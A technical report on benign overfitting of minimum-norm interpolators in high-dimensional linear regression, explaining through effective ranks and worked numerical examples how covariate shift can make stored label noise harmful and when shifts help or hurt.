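# Benign Overfitting Under Covariate Shift

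## Background: interpolation, benign overfitting and covariate shift

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every training label exactly, including the labels' random errors, and still predicts new data almost as well as any model could. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use, while the relation between input and label stays the same. Most of the theory of benign overfitting assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. This report examines how exactly fitted models perform when the two distributions differ.

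*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that classical statistical learning theory ties good prediction to the capacity of a model class, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is small relative to the sample, training error and test error are close for every model in the class. Large neural networks have so much capacity that these guarantees no longer usefully limit the gap between the two errors. Yet networks trained until they fit noisy image labels perfectly still predict respectably, which the older theory had not led people to expect. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studied this effect in linear regression, the simplest setting in which it might recur, and most of the later theory builds on its results.

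### The linear model

A training set holds n samples. Each pairs an input vector x of d numbers with a label

y = xᵀβ + ε,

where β is the unknown vector of true coefficients and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The training inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ_S. Stack them as the rows of an n × d matrix X, and the labels in a vector y. When d exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors b satisfy Xb = y. Any such vector is an interpolator, and the shortest of them is the minimum-norm interpolator

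β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Theorists concentrate on the minimum-norm interpolator because gradient descent started from zero converges to it without an explicit penalty on large coefficients. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, so they stay in the span of those inputs, and the only interpolator in that span is the one with minimum norm.

Ridge regression adds a penalty τ on squared coefficient length to the average squared training error. Its solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nτI)⁻¹y, which returns the minimum-norm interpolator at τ = 0. (Several of the papers write a single symbol for the product nτ.)

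The excess risk of β̂ is its expected squared error on new inputs beyond that of the true coefficients. If the new inputs have covariance Σ, it equals (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β). Because β̂ is linear in the labels, the error splits into two parts, bias and variance. The bias is the error that would remain if the labels had no noise. It comes from the part of β orthogonal to all n training inputs, which the training data give no information about. The variance comes from Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, the coefficients that fit the noise. Averaged over the noise, the excess risk is the sum of the bias and the variance.

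### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, trace this "double descent" from early experiments to its later derivation in random feature models. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, give a formula for the peak. As the dimension d and sample size n grow with φ = d/n fixed, the variance in their model tends to σ²φ/(1 − φ) when φ is below 1 and σ²/(φ − 1) when φ is above 1, where σ² is the noise variance. This limit is σ² at φ = 0.5, 9σ² at 0.9, 10σ² at 1.1, σ² at 2 and 0.1σ² at 11. Near φ = 1, the matrix XXᵀ (or XᵀX, on the other side of the peak) has eigenvalues close to zero, so inverting it amplifies the noise. Above φ =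 1, adding dimensions creates more interpolators, and the minimum-norm one can fit the same noise with a smaller norm.

Benign overfitting needs low bias as well as falling variance. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the bias tends to (1 − 1/φ)‖β‖², since n samples span only a fraction 1/φ of the space. For large φ, the interpolator then does no better than a model that always predicts zero. Benign overfitting therefore needs the signal to lie in directions where the inputs have much higher variance than in the rest.

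### Effective ranks and the variance

Order the eigenvalues of Σ_S, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal axes, as λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and choose a cutoff k. The first k axes are the major directions and the others the minor directions. Write s_k = λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d for the total variance of the minor directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks:

r_k = s_k / λ_{k+1}  and  R_k = s_k² / (λ_{k+1}² + … + λ_d²).

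Both r_k and R_k equal d − k when the minor eigenvalues are all the same, and both approach 1 when one of them is much larger than the others combined. Between these extremes, R_k is at least r_k and at most r_k².

The cutoff in the theorem is the smallest k at which r_k reaches bn, for a constant b larger than 1. If that k is below a fixed fraction of n, the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator is of order

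σ²(k/n + n/R_k),

and the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants. If no cutoff that small exists, the expected excess risk stays above a constant multiple of σ² and overfitting is not benign. The proof assumes that the inputs, once rotated and rescaled to unit variance, have independent coordinates with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

The term k/n is the usual variance term for estimating k coefficients from n samples. The term n/R_k comes from noise that the fit has put into the minor directions, and it is small when those directions far outnumber the samples and have similar variances. Suppose n is 1,000, ten major directions have variance 1, and 100,000 minor directions have variance 0.001 each. Then k/n and n/R_k are both 0.01, and the variance is about 0.02σ² up to constants. With only 5,000 minor directions, n/R_k would be 0.2.

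For the whole excess risk to vanish, Bartlett and colleagues also require r_0/n to go to zero, which (with the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1) keeps the total input variance small relative to n. So there must be many minor directions with very little total variance. In a fixed infinite-dimensional space, these conditions are hard to satisfy together. If λ_i decays like i⁻ᵃ(ln(i + 1))⁻ᶜ, overfitting is benign only when a is exactly 1 and c is above 1. The conditions are much easier to satisfy when the dimension is finite and grows faster than n. The eigenvalues can then even decay exponentially, provided that every direction also carries a little extra variance, whose total is small relative to n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this finite-dimensional case as generic and the fixed infinite-dimensional one as a curiosity.

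### Why weak directions act as a ridge penalty

The mechanism takes only a few lines. Any interpolator consists of k major coefficients b_k and d − k minor ones. The major coefficients leave a residual e = y − X_k b_k on the training labels, where X_k holds the major columns of X, and the minor coefficients must reproduce that residual exactly. The shortest minor vector that does so has squared length eᵀ(X_{−k}X_{−k}ᵀ)⁻¹e, with X_{−k} the remaining columns. In a space of very many weak directions, the minor parts of any two samples are nearly orthogonal and each has squared length near s_k. The matrix X_{−k}X_{−k}ᵀ is therefore close to s_k times the identity, and the minimum-norm interpolator approximately minimises

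‖b_k‖² + ‖y − X_k b_k‖² / s_k.

Multiplying this through by s_k gives ridge regression on the major directions alone, with nτ = s_k. This implicit penalty arises because fitting the residual with the minor directions makes the coefficient vector longer.

The coefficients that store the noise barely affect the prediction at a new test point, because the point's minor part is almost orthogonal to those of all the training samples. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains this intuition. Averaging the squared effect of these coefficients gives σ²n(λ_{k+1}² + … + λ_d²)/s_k², which is the term σ²n/R_k again.

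Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, turned this picture into bounds for any penalty τ ≥ 0. Up to constants, the bias is at most

(λ_{k+1}β_{k+1}² + … + λ_dβ_d²) + (τ + s_k/n)² (β_1²/λ_1 + … + β_k²/λ_k).

The first bracket is the signal in the minor directions, which all goes into the error because the estimator does not learn those coefficients. The rest comes from shrinking the major coefficients. The explicit penalty τ and the built-in penalty s_k/n enter only through their sum, and the same holds in the variance bound, where nτ + s_k replaces s_k. In the numerical example s_k/n is 0.1, so shrinkage adds about 0.01 times the squared length of the major coefficients to the error. The bounds require that, with high probability, the largest eigenvalue of X_{−k}X_{−k}ᵀ + nτI is at most a constant multiple of the smallest. Tsigler and Bartlett also prove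 matching lower bounds when the coordinates are independent and the signs of the true coefficients are drawn at random.

A good fit therefore depends on the true coefficients as well as the spectrum. The coefficients must lie mostly along the major directions of the covariance, and these directions must have enough variance to outweigh the built-in penalty. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, include this alignment of signal and covariance among the necessary and sufficient conditions for the minimum-norm interpolator.

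### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Many interpolators neither approach the best possible error nor fail outright. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted learning methods by the limit of their expected error as n grows. In regression, overfitting is benign if the excess risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive finite number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. (In classification the catastrophic limit is the error of random guessing.)

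Predicting with the label of the nearest training point and interpolating with a Laplace kernel are both tempered. More generally, for kernels whose eigenvalues decay like i⁻ᵃ with a > 1, Mallinar and colleagues find that label noise of variance σ² leaves an excess risk of (a − 1)σ². Interpolation with a Gaussian kernel and regression exactly at the double-descent peak are catastrophic. Deep networks were tempered in their experiments. When a wide residual network was trained to fit noisy labels on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, its test error stayed above zero as the training set grew, and the error rose with the noise. Stopping the training early made such networks benign. These results don't contradict the linear theorems, which assume either that the dimension grows with n or that the eigenvalues decay very slowly, as described above, while Mallinar and colleagues hold the task fixed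 and add samples.

Whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic also depends on the signal. Li and Sonthalia study inputs with variance γ in one strong direction and variance 1 in the many others. They take the proportional limit first and then let φ grow. If the true coefficients point along the strong direction, overfitting is tempered when γ stays constant, catastrophic when γ grows, but more slowly than φ², and benign only when γ grows faster than φ². So overfitting first gets worse as the signal direction strengthens, then improves. The bias bound of Tsigler and Bartlett explains this. The built-in penalty s_k/n is about φ here, so a strong direction with variance above φ contributes a bias of about φ²/γ, which vanishes only if γ grows faster than φ². Part of the effect is due to scale, because the signal itself has variance γ, and the error relative to that variance already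 shrinks once γ grows faster than φ.

### How general the phenomenon is

Almost all the results so far concern Euclidean length, which suits gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam and Muon tend to find solutions that are small in other norms, and until recently the theory for those norms relied on Gaussian inputs. Two papers from autumn 2026 remove much of that restriction. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove benign overfitting for minimum-ℓ_p-norm interpolation with any p above 1, including p = ∞, for inputs with independent, light-tailed coordinates. At p = 2, with equal minor variances, their condition reduces to a compact form of the Bartlett result: the total minor variance must be far below n, and n far below the number of minor directions. Adamczak and colleagues cover every exponent strictly between 1 and infinity under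 three sets of assumptions on the inputs, one of which requires only mild moment conditions.

The exponent 1 is a real boundary. Earlier work showed that minimum-ℓ_1-norm interpolation can be benign for Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir show that when the inputs are plus or minus a constant with equal probability, and the label noise is suitable, the excess risk grows at least like σ² log n with constant probability. So, at least for this norm, a proof for Gaussian inputs is weak evidence about other data.

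Benign overfitting can also fail when data sources are merged. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (Liu and Xia, 2026) considers two statistically dependent groups of inputs used for the same regression task. If both groups' covariances fully meet the effective-rank conditions, every possible joint covariance does too. Otherwise, two groups that are each benign on their own can produce a harmful fit when combined.

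Benign overfitting is unlikely when the dimension is low and fixed. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, study functions that fit noisy data exactly while staying nearly as smooth as possible, with smoothness measured by the size of their derivatives up to some order. For a range of smoothness orders, the excess risk of every such function stays above a positive constant however large n becomes. This happens because a smooth function that passes through a badly mislabelled point is also wrong in a neighbourhood of that point. These neighbourhoods shrink as samples accumulate, but their number grows fast enough that together they still cover a constant share of the space. Benign overfitting also fails in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, but for a different reason. Farghly and colleagues prove that the training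 and test losses of these models cannot both be small unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. The test error then follows the classical U-shape as the model grows, with no second descent.

Even without label noise, exact fitting can require more data than necessary. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a stylised design with one strong direction of variance γ and d weak ones, where the weak parts of the training samples are exactly orthogonal. The interpolator predicts well only when the number of samples n is far above d/γ, whereas the best combination of the same training inputs only needs n far above d/γ². With d = 50,000 and γ = 100, the interpolator's error at n = 500 is still 0.2525, on a scale where predicting zero scores 1. The best combination reaches the same error with about 15 samples. The interpolator does worse because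 its built-in penalty, d/n = 100, equals γ, which halves the one coefficient that matters and leaves a squared error of about a quarter.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a philosophical objection to explanations of interpolation that appeal to the "simplicity" of a low-norm solution. They argue that these explanations lack a general theorem connecting simplicity to good prediction, which the classical theory had. The linear theory partly supports their objection. In the linear theory, a theorem connects small norm to good prediction, but only under stated conditions on the covariance and the signal.

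### Bounds up to constants and exact limits

Theorems in this field come in two forms. One is the finite-sample bound, such as those of Bartlett and colleagues and Tsigler and Bartlett. It holds at any sample size for any covariance that meets its conditions, and the dimension may grow at any rate or be infinite, but it contains an unspecified constant factor. We can therefore use such a bound to determine whether the error vanishes and how fast, but not whether a change in the test data raises the error by a tenth or doubles it.

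An exact limit gives the precise value. It requires the proportional regime, in which d/n tends to a fixed φ, and usually more structure in the data. The variance formulas in the discussion of double descent are exact limits, as are the later results on random features. For inputs with equal variance in all directions, the finite-sample theorem gives a variance of order σ²/φ, while the exact limit is σ²/(φ − 1). The second expression is 10% larger than the first at φ = 11 and twice as large at φ = 2. Near φ = 1 the finite-sample condition r_k ≥ bn fails, so the theorem gives no upper bound at the peak. For these inputs, the variance does not tend to zero at any fixed φ, so benign overfitting in the strict sense appears only in a second limit, as φ itself grows.

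### Covariate shift

Suppose the training inputs come from a source distribution and the test inputs from a target distribution, with covariance matrices E[xxᵀ] equal to Σ_S and Σ_T respectively. Under covariate shift, the labels in both follow y = xᵀβ + ε with the same β. For example, a hospital might train a risk model on its own patients and then apply it to an older population. This is covariate shift if patients with the same age and test results have the same risk in both groups. If a new treatment has lowered the risk of such patients, the relation between input and label has also changed, so the problem is no longer covariate shift alone.

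*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of covariate shift from that of a change in the coefficients in its formula for the target error. If the target has its own coefficients β_T, the excess risk gains the term (β − β_T)ᵀΣ_T(β − β_T) and a cross-term. The first term depends on neither the sample size nor the estimator, so more source data cannot reduce it. Under covariate shift both terms are zero. This separation requires the true relation to be linear. If it were curved, the best linear predictor would depend on where the inputs lie, and a shift in the inputs alone would change it.

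What remains is

excess risk = (β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ_T (β̂ − β).

The source data alone determine the error vector β̂ − β, which combines error from shrinking the coefficients in the major directions with error from fitting noise using the minor directions. The target covariance determines how much each part contributes to the excess risk on the target distribution. The error from fitting noise is harmless only if the test inputs vary little along the minor directions.

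## How a change in the test inputs exposes fitted noise

If Σ_T has the same axes as Σ_S, with variance μ_i along axis i, the excess risk on the target is a weighted sum of squared coefficient errors:

excess risk = μ_1(β̂_1 − β_1)² + … + μ_d(β̂_d − β_d)².

Bartlett and colleagues point out that the covariance has two roles in the ordinary theory. It determines how the fit distributes label noise among the coefficients and how heavily an error in each coefficient counts toward the test error. When training and test inputs have the same covariance, the minor directions together absorb nearly all the noise and also have the lowest weights, so the noise adds little to the test error. Under covariate shift, the training covariance Σ_S distributes the noise, but the test covariance Σ_T sets the weights, and it can differ from Σ_S.

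### A million weak directions

Suppose n is 1,000, ten major directions have variance 1, and a million minor directions have variance 0.00001 each. The minor variances sum to s_k = 10, so the built-in penalty s_k/n is 0.01, which barely shrinks the major coefficients. The figures that follow are accurate up to constant factors.

Label noise gives each major coefficient an expected squared error of about σ²/n, or 0.001σ². For a minor direction of variance λ_i, the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator gives about σ²nλ_i/s_k², which is 0.0001σ² here. The errors in the million minor directions add up to 100σ², compared with 0.01σ² for the ten major directions, so about 99.99% of the squared coefficient error from noise lies in the minor directions. On the source, the weight of 0.00001 on each minor direction reduces their total from 100σ² to 0.001σ².

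The table gives the excess risk from noise on four targets. The trained model is the same in every row.

| Target | Major directions | Minor directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 0.01σ² | 0.001σ² | 0.011σ² |
| Minor variances 10 times larger | 0.01σ² | 0.01σ² | 0.02σ² |
| Minor variances 1,000 times larger | 0.01σ² | 1σ² | about 1σ² |
| Variance 1 in every direction | 0.01σ² | 100σ² | about 100σ² |

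Mallinar and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds with this structure for covariances that share their axes. The tenfold increase in the minor variances less than doubles the excess risk, because the minor directions contributed little to it under the source distribution. With the thousandfold increase, each minor direction still has only a hundredth of the variance of a major one, and a plot of the largest principal components of the test inputs would look much as before, yet the excess risk is as large as the label noise. Independent measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate of the test inputs would produce almost this target covariance, if the labels depend on the inputs as recorded. In the last row, a typical prediction is wrong by ten standard deviations of the label noise.

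### Spread shifts and concentrated shifts

Raising the variance of one minor direction to 1, with the other 999,999 unchanged, multiplies that direction's variance by 100,000. But the squared error from noise in its coefficient is only 0.0001σ², so the excess risk from noise rises by 0.0001σ². Adding 1σ² would take 10,000 such directions.

When the minor directions all have the same source variance, as here, the extra error from fitted noise depends only on the total variance that the target adds to them. Each unit of added variance increases the error by 0.0001σ², whether it falls on one direction or is spread across all of them. A shift spread across many directions is dangerous because it can add a large total while the variance in each direction stays small. The thousandfold increase in the table adds almost 10,000 units.

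A concentrated shift increases the excess risk mainly through signal that the interpolator failed to recover. The interpolator recovers roughly a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + s_k/n) of the true coefficient along a direction with variance λ_i, which is 99% for a major direction and 0.1% for a minor one. On the source, missing a true coefficient of 1 in a minor direction adds only 0.00001 to the excess risk. If the target gives that direction variance 1, the same missing coefficient adds almost 1. With σ² = 1, that is about 10,000 times what the shift adds through noise. The bias bounds of Mallinar and colleagues accordingly count signal in the minor directions at its full target variance, as if the model had learned none of it.

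Shifts spread over many minor directions therefore increase test error mainly through variance, while shifts concentrated in one direction do so mainly through bias. The fit spreads noise almost evenly over the minor directions, so each holds little of it, but the signal can lie entirely in one direction. The distinction weakens if the true coefficients have a large component spread over many minor directions, because a spread shift then also increases the error from signal the fit missed. A concentrated shift of this size is harmless if the shifted direction carries no signal.

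### When the training inputs change too

The effects are different when the covariance changes in training and test together. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) studies this case, using a standard formula that approximates the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. It proves that changing k directions by any amount moves its measure of the variance by at most 3k/n. (When the measure is small, it nearly equals the variance divided by σ².) In the example, one direction could grow to variance 1,000,000 in both training and test, and the error from noise would rise by no more than about 0.003σ², because the training data would include the strong direction and the model would estimate its coefficient accurately. If the direction grew only at test time, the old coefficient error of 0.0001σ² would be multiplied by a million, contributing 100σ² to the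 test error.

A change in covariance can also do more harm when the training inputs share it than when only the test inputs change. Imanov and colleagues construct a benign covariance with n² minor directions and raise n of them until they hold half of the minor variance. Overfitting is then no longer benign, because the variance tends to about 0.17σ² instead of zero. In the running example, this means raising 1,000 of the million minor directions to variance 0.01. The effective rank R_k falls from a million to about 4,000, and the fit concentrates much of the noise in only as many directions as there are samples. If only the test inputs change, the fit has already spread the noise over all million directions, so the 10 units of variance added to the target add only 0.001σ² to the error.

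So a theorem about how sensitive benign overfitting is to its covariance does not settle how it responds to covariate shift.

### Why an isotropic target is harmful

The last row of the table reflects a general conflict between benign overfitting and isotropic targets, which have the same variance in every direction. If that variance is 1, the excess risk is simply the squared length of β̂ − β. Its noise part is the squared length of Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, and averaging over the noise gives

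σ² × (the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ).

Because the minor part of XXᵀ is close to s_k times the identity and the major part has rank k, all but k of the n eigenvalues are close to s_k, and the others are larger. With k far below n, the noise part is about

nσ²/s_k,

which is 1,000σ²/10 = 100σ² in the example.

This expression is σ² divided by the built-in penalty s_k/n. The interpolator can learn the signal in the major directions only if that penalty is small compared with their variances. But when the penalty is small, the minor directions have little total variance, so they need large coefficients to fit the noise in the training labels. A small penalty therefore protects the signal on the source but also makes the fitted noise large when every direction counts equally.

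A cruder bound makes the conflict precise without any assumption about effective ranks. The reciprocals of n positive numbers sum to at least n² divided by the sum of the numbers. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ sum on average to n times the total input variance, tr Σ_S. The expected noise part is thus at least nσ²/tr Σ_S, or 50σ² in the example. Since the conditions for benign overfitting make tr Σ_S/n go to zero, the excess risk on the isotropic target grows without limit at a fixed noise level, even as the excess risk on the source vanishes. (The proof by Bartlett and colleagues that this condition is necessary leaves a gap of a logarithmic factor, so the argument does not cover cases at the very edge.)

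Several papers on the length of the interpolator reached the same quantity for other purposes:

- Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, analysed a Gaussian model shaped like the running example, with a few signal features and a growing number of "junk" features of fixed total variance. As the number of junk features goes to infinity, the expected squared length of β̂ tends to nσ² divided by that total variance, plus a bounded term.
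- Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove for Gaussian inputs that the length is at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/s_k) when the minor directions have large effective ranks.
- Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove a lower bound of order nσ²/s_k on the expected squared length in the benign regime. Their inputs need not be Gaussian, but must have independent, light-tailed coordinates once rotated and rescaled.

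The lengths of β̂ and β̂ − β differ by at most ‖β‖. If the true coefficients stay bounded, these results therefore carry over to the excess risk on the isotropic target.

In the example, the target's total input variance is about a million, against 20 for the source. If the target were scaled down to match the source's total, each direction would have variance 0.00002 and the fitted noise would add only 0.002σ² to the excess risk, less than on the source. But the signal's variance would shrink by the same factor. On any isotropic target, whatever its scale, the interpolator's excess risk is ‖β̂ − β‖²/‖β‖² times that of a model that always predicts zero. With ‖β‖² = σ² = 1, this ratio is about 100, so rescaling the target changes the absolute size of the errors but doesn't make the model worth using.

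An explicit ridge penalty reduces the fitted noise but doesn't always solve the problem. Tang and colleagues give a case where an isotropic target slows the convergence of ridge regression at every penalty.

### Why validation on source data misses the problem

The usual check for overfitting is to measure the error on held-out data. If these data come from the source, they weight the coefficient errors by Σ_S, so errors in the minor directions barely show. A model that is given the ten major directions and fits only those by least squares has an excess risk from noise of about 0.010σ², both on the source and on the target with variance 1 everywhere. The interpolator's excess risk from noise is about 0.011σ² on the source but about 100σ² on that target.

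The difference on the source would be hard even to detect with a validation set. With Gaussian label noise, the mean squared error over 10,000 validation samples has a standard error of about 0.014σ², which is larger than the interpolator's entire excess risk. With a much larger validation set, one could detect the gap of 0.001σ² but would still have no reason to think it important.

Validation on source data can also favour the model that does worse on the target. Doubling the training set in the example to 2,000 samples lowers the excess risk from noise on the source from 0.011σ² to 0.007σ², because the major coefficients become more accurate. On the isotropic target, it raises that risk from 100σ² to 200σ², because the model must now use the same minor directions to fit the noise in twice as many labels. The two risks continue to move in opposite directions until n reaches roughly 3,000,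 after which the source risk rises too.

Some signs of fitted noise can be checked without target labels. After training, one can compute the squared length of β̂, and an unexpectedly large value suggests stored noise. With unlabelled target inputs, one can also compare the average squared prediction on the target with that on the source. In the example, stored noise adds about 100σ² to the average on the isotropic target. Neither check can reveal signal that the model failed to learn, because a missing coefficient makes the predictions too small.

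Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found a similar reversal in classification. Across many models and datasets, higher accuracy on the source usually goes with higher accuracy on the target. The team fine-tuned more than 400 image networks on satellite photographs in which the geographic region was correlated with the label, and added label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels had no added noise, and positive but weaker when networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. This suggests that the reversal depends on whether the network fits the noise, not only on whether the data contain it.

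Their linear simulation is closer to the example, with one informative feature among 300 and an ℓ_1-penalized logistic regression as the classifier. When the labels were noisy, adding training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, and the classifier put more weight on the uninformative features.

These experiments support the mechanism, but they don't test the formulas above. The image experiments also change the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label, which goes beyond covariate shift. In the linear simulation, the shift moves the mean of the uninformative features, and its effect depends on the direction of the move. The reversal was strongest when the mean moved directly against the learned weights, and the usual positive relation returned as the angle approached 90 degrees. An increase in variance across all the minor directions raises the error without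 any such alignment, because squared error penalises deviations of either sign.

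## Rescaled directions: which shifts help and which hurt

A covariate shift can raise the variance in some directions and lower it in others, so its net effect on the error is not obvious. Mallinar and colleagues work out when such a shift helps or hurts the minimum-norm interpolator. They assume that the source and target covariances share their eigenvectors, so a shift only rescales the variance along each axis, from λ_i to μ_i. They also assume that the training inputs, once rotated and rescaled to unit variance, have independent coordinates.

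### A ratio in every term

Their upper bound on the target variance is, up to a constant,

(σ²/n) Σ_{i≤k} (μ_i/λ_i) + (σ²n/s_k²) Σ_{i>k} (μ_i/λ_i) λ_i².

Without a shift every ratio μ_i/λ_i is 1, and the expression reduces to σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

The first sum gives every major direction's ratio the same weight. One extra unit of target variance along major direction i therefore costs σ²/(nλ_i). It costs ten times as much where the source variance was 0.1 as where it was 1, because the training data determine the weaker direction's coefficient less accurately. In the minor directions this is reversed. The factor λ_i² outweighs the λ_i in the denominator, so an extra unit costs σ²nλ_i/s_k², which is smallest where the source variance was smallest. In the extreme case, a direction with no variance at all in training has an infinite ratio but adds no noise to the error, since the interpolator gives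 it a coefficient of exactly zero. (Any signal in that direction is lost, of course.)

The lower bound has the same ratios as the upper bound. The two match up to constants if r_k is at least bn for some constant b above 1, a condition that also appears in the theory without a shift. The constants can be large. For b = 2, the upper bound may exceed the lower by a factor of 36 times the square of a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

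The bias is harder to bound. On the source, a true coefficient of 1 adds about λ_i to the bias in a minor direction and about (s_k/n)²/λ_i in a major one. On the target, each contribution changes by a factor of μ_i/λ_i. If the signs of the true coefficients are random, the sum of these contributions is a lower bound on the expected bias, up to constants.

It is not always an upper bound, because the minor directions must also fit the part of the labels that the shrunken major coefficients leave out. The earlier example has 1,000 samples, ten major directions of variance 1 and a million minor directions of variance 0.00001. Shrinking a major coefficient of 1 by 1% leaves a residual of variance 0.0001 in the labels, which affects the fit like label noise of that variance. On the target with variance 1 in every direction, noise adds about 100 times its own variance to the error, so this residual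 adds 0.01, while the shrinkage itself adds only 0.0001.

Mallinar and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the bias, and the two can differ by a large factor. The factor is at most the squared length of the true coefficient vector divided by its smallest non-zero squared entry, times 1 + λ_1/(bλ_{k+1}). With ten equal major coefficients in the example, and b set to 1,000 (the highest value that spectrum allows), this comes to about 1,000. The factor grows with the contrast between major and minor variances, which benign overfitting depends on. The factor doesn't depend on the target, so a more severe shift doesn't loosen the bounds. Tang and colleagues point out that the upper bound is loose even without a shift, a case for which Tsigler and Bartlett had already proved a sharp bound.

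### Beneficial and malignant shifts

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the interpolator's excess risk is lower on the target than on the source, and malignant if it is higher. They classify shifts by variance alone, because the bias was negligible in their experiments with benign source covariances. This classification leaves out the concentrated shifts described earlier, which increase excess risk through bias because the interpolator misses part of the signal.

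Suppose the target multiplies every major variance by α and every minor variance by β. (Both are plain numbers, and this β is not the coefficient vector.) Up to constants in each term, the variance changes by

σ² [(α − 1) k/n + (β − 1) n/R_k].

The shift is beneficial if at least one factor is below 1 and neither is above it, and malignant if at least one is above 1 and neither is below it. Neither case really needs the theorem, because lowering some of the weights μ_i without raising others cannot increase the bias, variance or excess risk of any estimator.

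The theorem is needed when one factor is above 1 and the other below. The outcome then depends on how the error on the source divides between major and minor directions, and the bounds put that division at roughly k/n to n/R_k. The two changes cancel when

R_k = (1 − β)n² / ((α − 1)k).

Below this value, in what Mallinar and colleagues call the mildly overparameterized regime, the minor directions contribute enough of the error to determine whether a shift helps or hurts. A shift with α > 1 and β < 1 is then beneficial, and one with α < 1 and β > 1 is malignant. Above it, in the severely overparameterized regime, the major directions determine the outcome, so the first kind of shift is malignant and the second is beneficial. The regimes are defined in the limit, with n/R_k growing faster than Ck/n in the mild regime and more slowly in the severe one, where C = |α − 1|/|1 − β|. If the two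 quantities stay within a constant factor of each other, the theorem does not determine whether the shift is beneficial or malignant.

The table evaluates the formula for n = 60 and k = 10, with entries in units of σ².

| Shift | Variance at R_k = 150 | Variance at R_k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| α = 2, β = 2 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| α = 2, β = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
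| α = 0.1, β = 2 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

In the fourth row, the target can have almost twice the total variance of the source, because the major directions hold nearly all of it when the minor ones are very weak. Yet at R_k = 150 the interpolator has lower error on the target. The major directions' contribution to the error rises from 0.17 to 0.33, but the minor directions' contribution falls by more, from 0.40 to 0.04. In the last row, the total variance falls by about nine tenths and the error rises. Mallinar and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for sample size and dimension growing at the same rate, in which a larger total variance on the target meant a harder target.

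Whether a model is mildly or severely overparameterized depends on the shift as well as the model. In the example with a million minor directions, α = 0.5 and β = 2 fall in the severe regime, and the variance drops from 0.011σ² to 0.007σ². With α = 0.5 and β = 1,000, the same model is mildly overparameterized, and its variance rises to about 1σ². For some shifts the mild regime is empty. At n = 60 and k = 10, the crossover for α = 10 and β = 0.5 would lie at R_k = 20, but the bounds require R_k to exceed n, so by the formula that shift is malignant at every R_k the bounds cover.

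### A simulated crossover

Mallinar and colleagues simulated the fourth row of the table. They drew 60 samples with variance 1 in ten directions and 0.000001 in the rest, varied the input dimension p, and averaged over 100 runs. The target doubled the ten large variances and cut the others to a tenth. All the minor variances are equal, so R_k is simply p − 10. The formula puts the crossover at

R_k = 0.9 × 3,600 / 10 = 324,

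or p = 334. The design isolates the variance well, since the minor directions are so weak that the fit hardly shrinks the major coefficients.

The measured curves cross on the overparameterized side, where the shift helps at smaller p and hurts at larger p. A second simulated target, with α = 0.1 and β = 2, shows the opposite change, as expected.

The number 324 is a rough estimate because it comes from k/n + n/R_k, which matches the source variance only up to constants. Imanov and colleagues use a sharper approximation that assigns each direction a learned fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ), with κ chosen so that the fractions sum to n. If D is the sum of their squares, the source variance is approximately σ²D/(n − D). In the simulation, the ten major fractions are almost 1 and the R_k minor fractions sum to about 50, so D is about 10 + 2,500/R_k. Under the shift, weighting the two parts by α and β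 changes the numerator's D to 20 + 250/R_k but doesn't change the denominator. The source and shifted variances are then equal at R_k = 225.

The simpler formula gives too high a value because it assumes all 60 samples push noise into the minor directions, although fitting the ten major coefficients uses up ten of them. Both formulas predict that the shift helps at R_k = 150 and hurts at 1,000, but at 300 one predicts that it helps and the other that it hurts. On the logarithmic axis that Mallinar and colleagues use for p, the two predicted crossings are close together, at about 5.5 and 5.8, so their plot is better evidence for the mechanism than for either predicted crossing.

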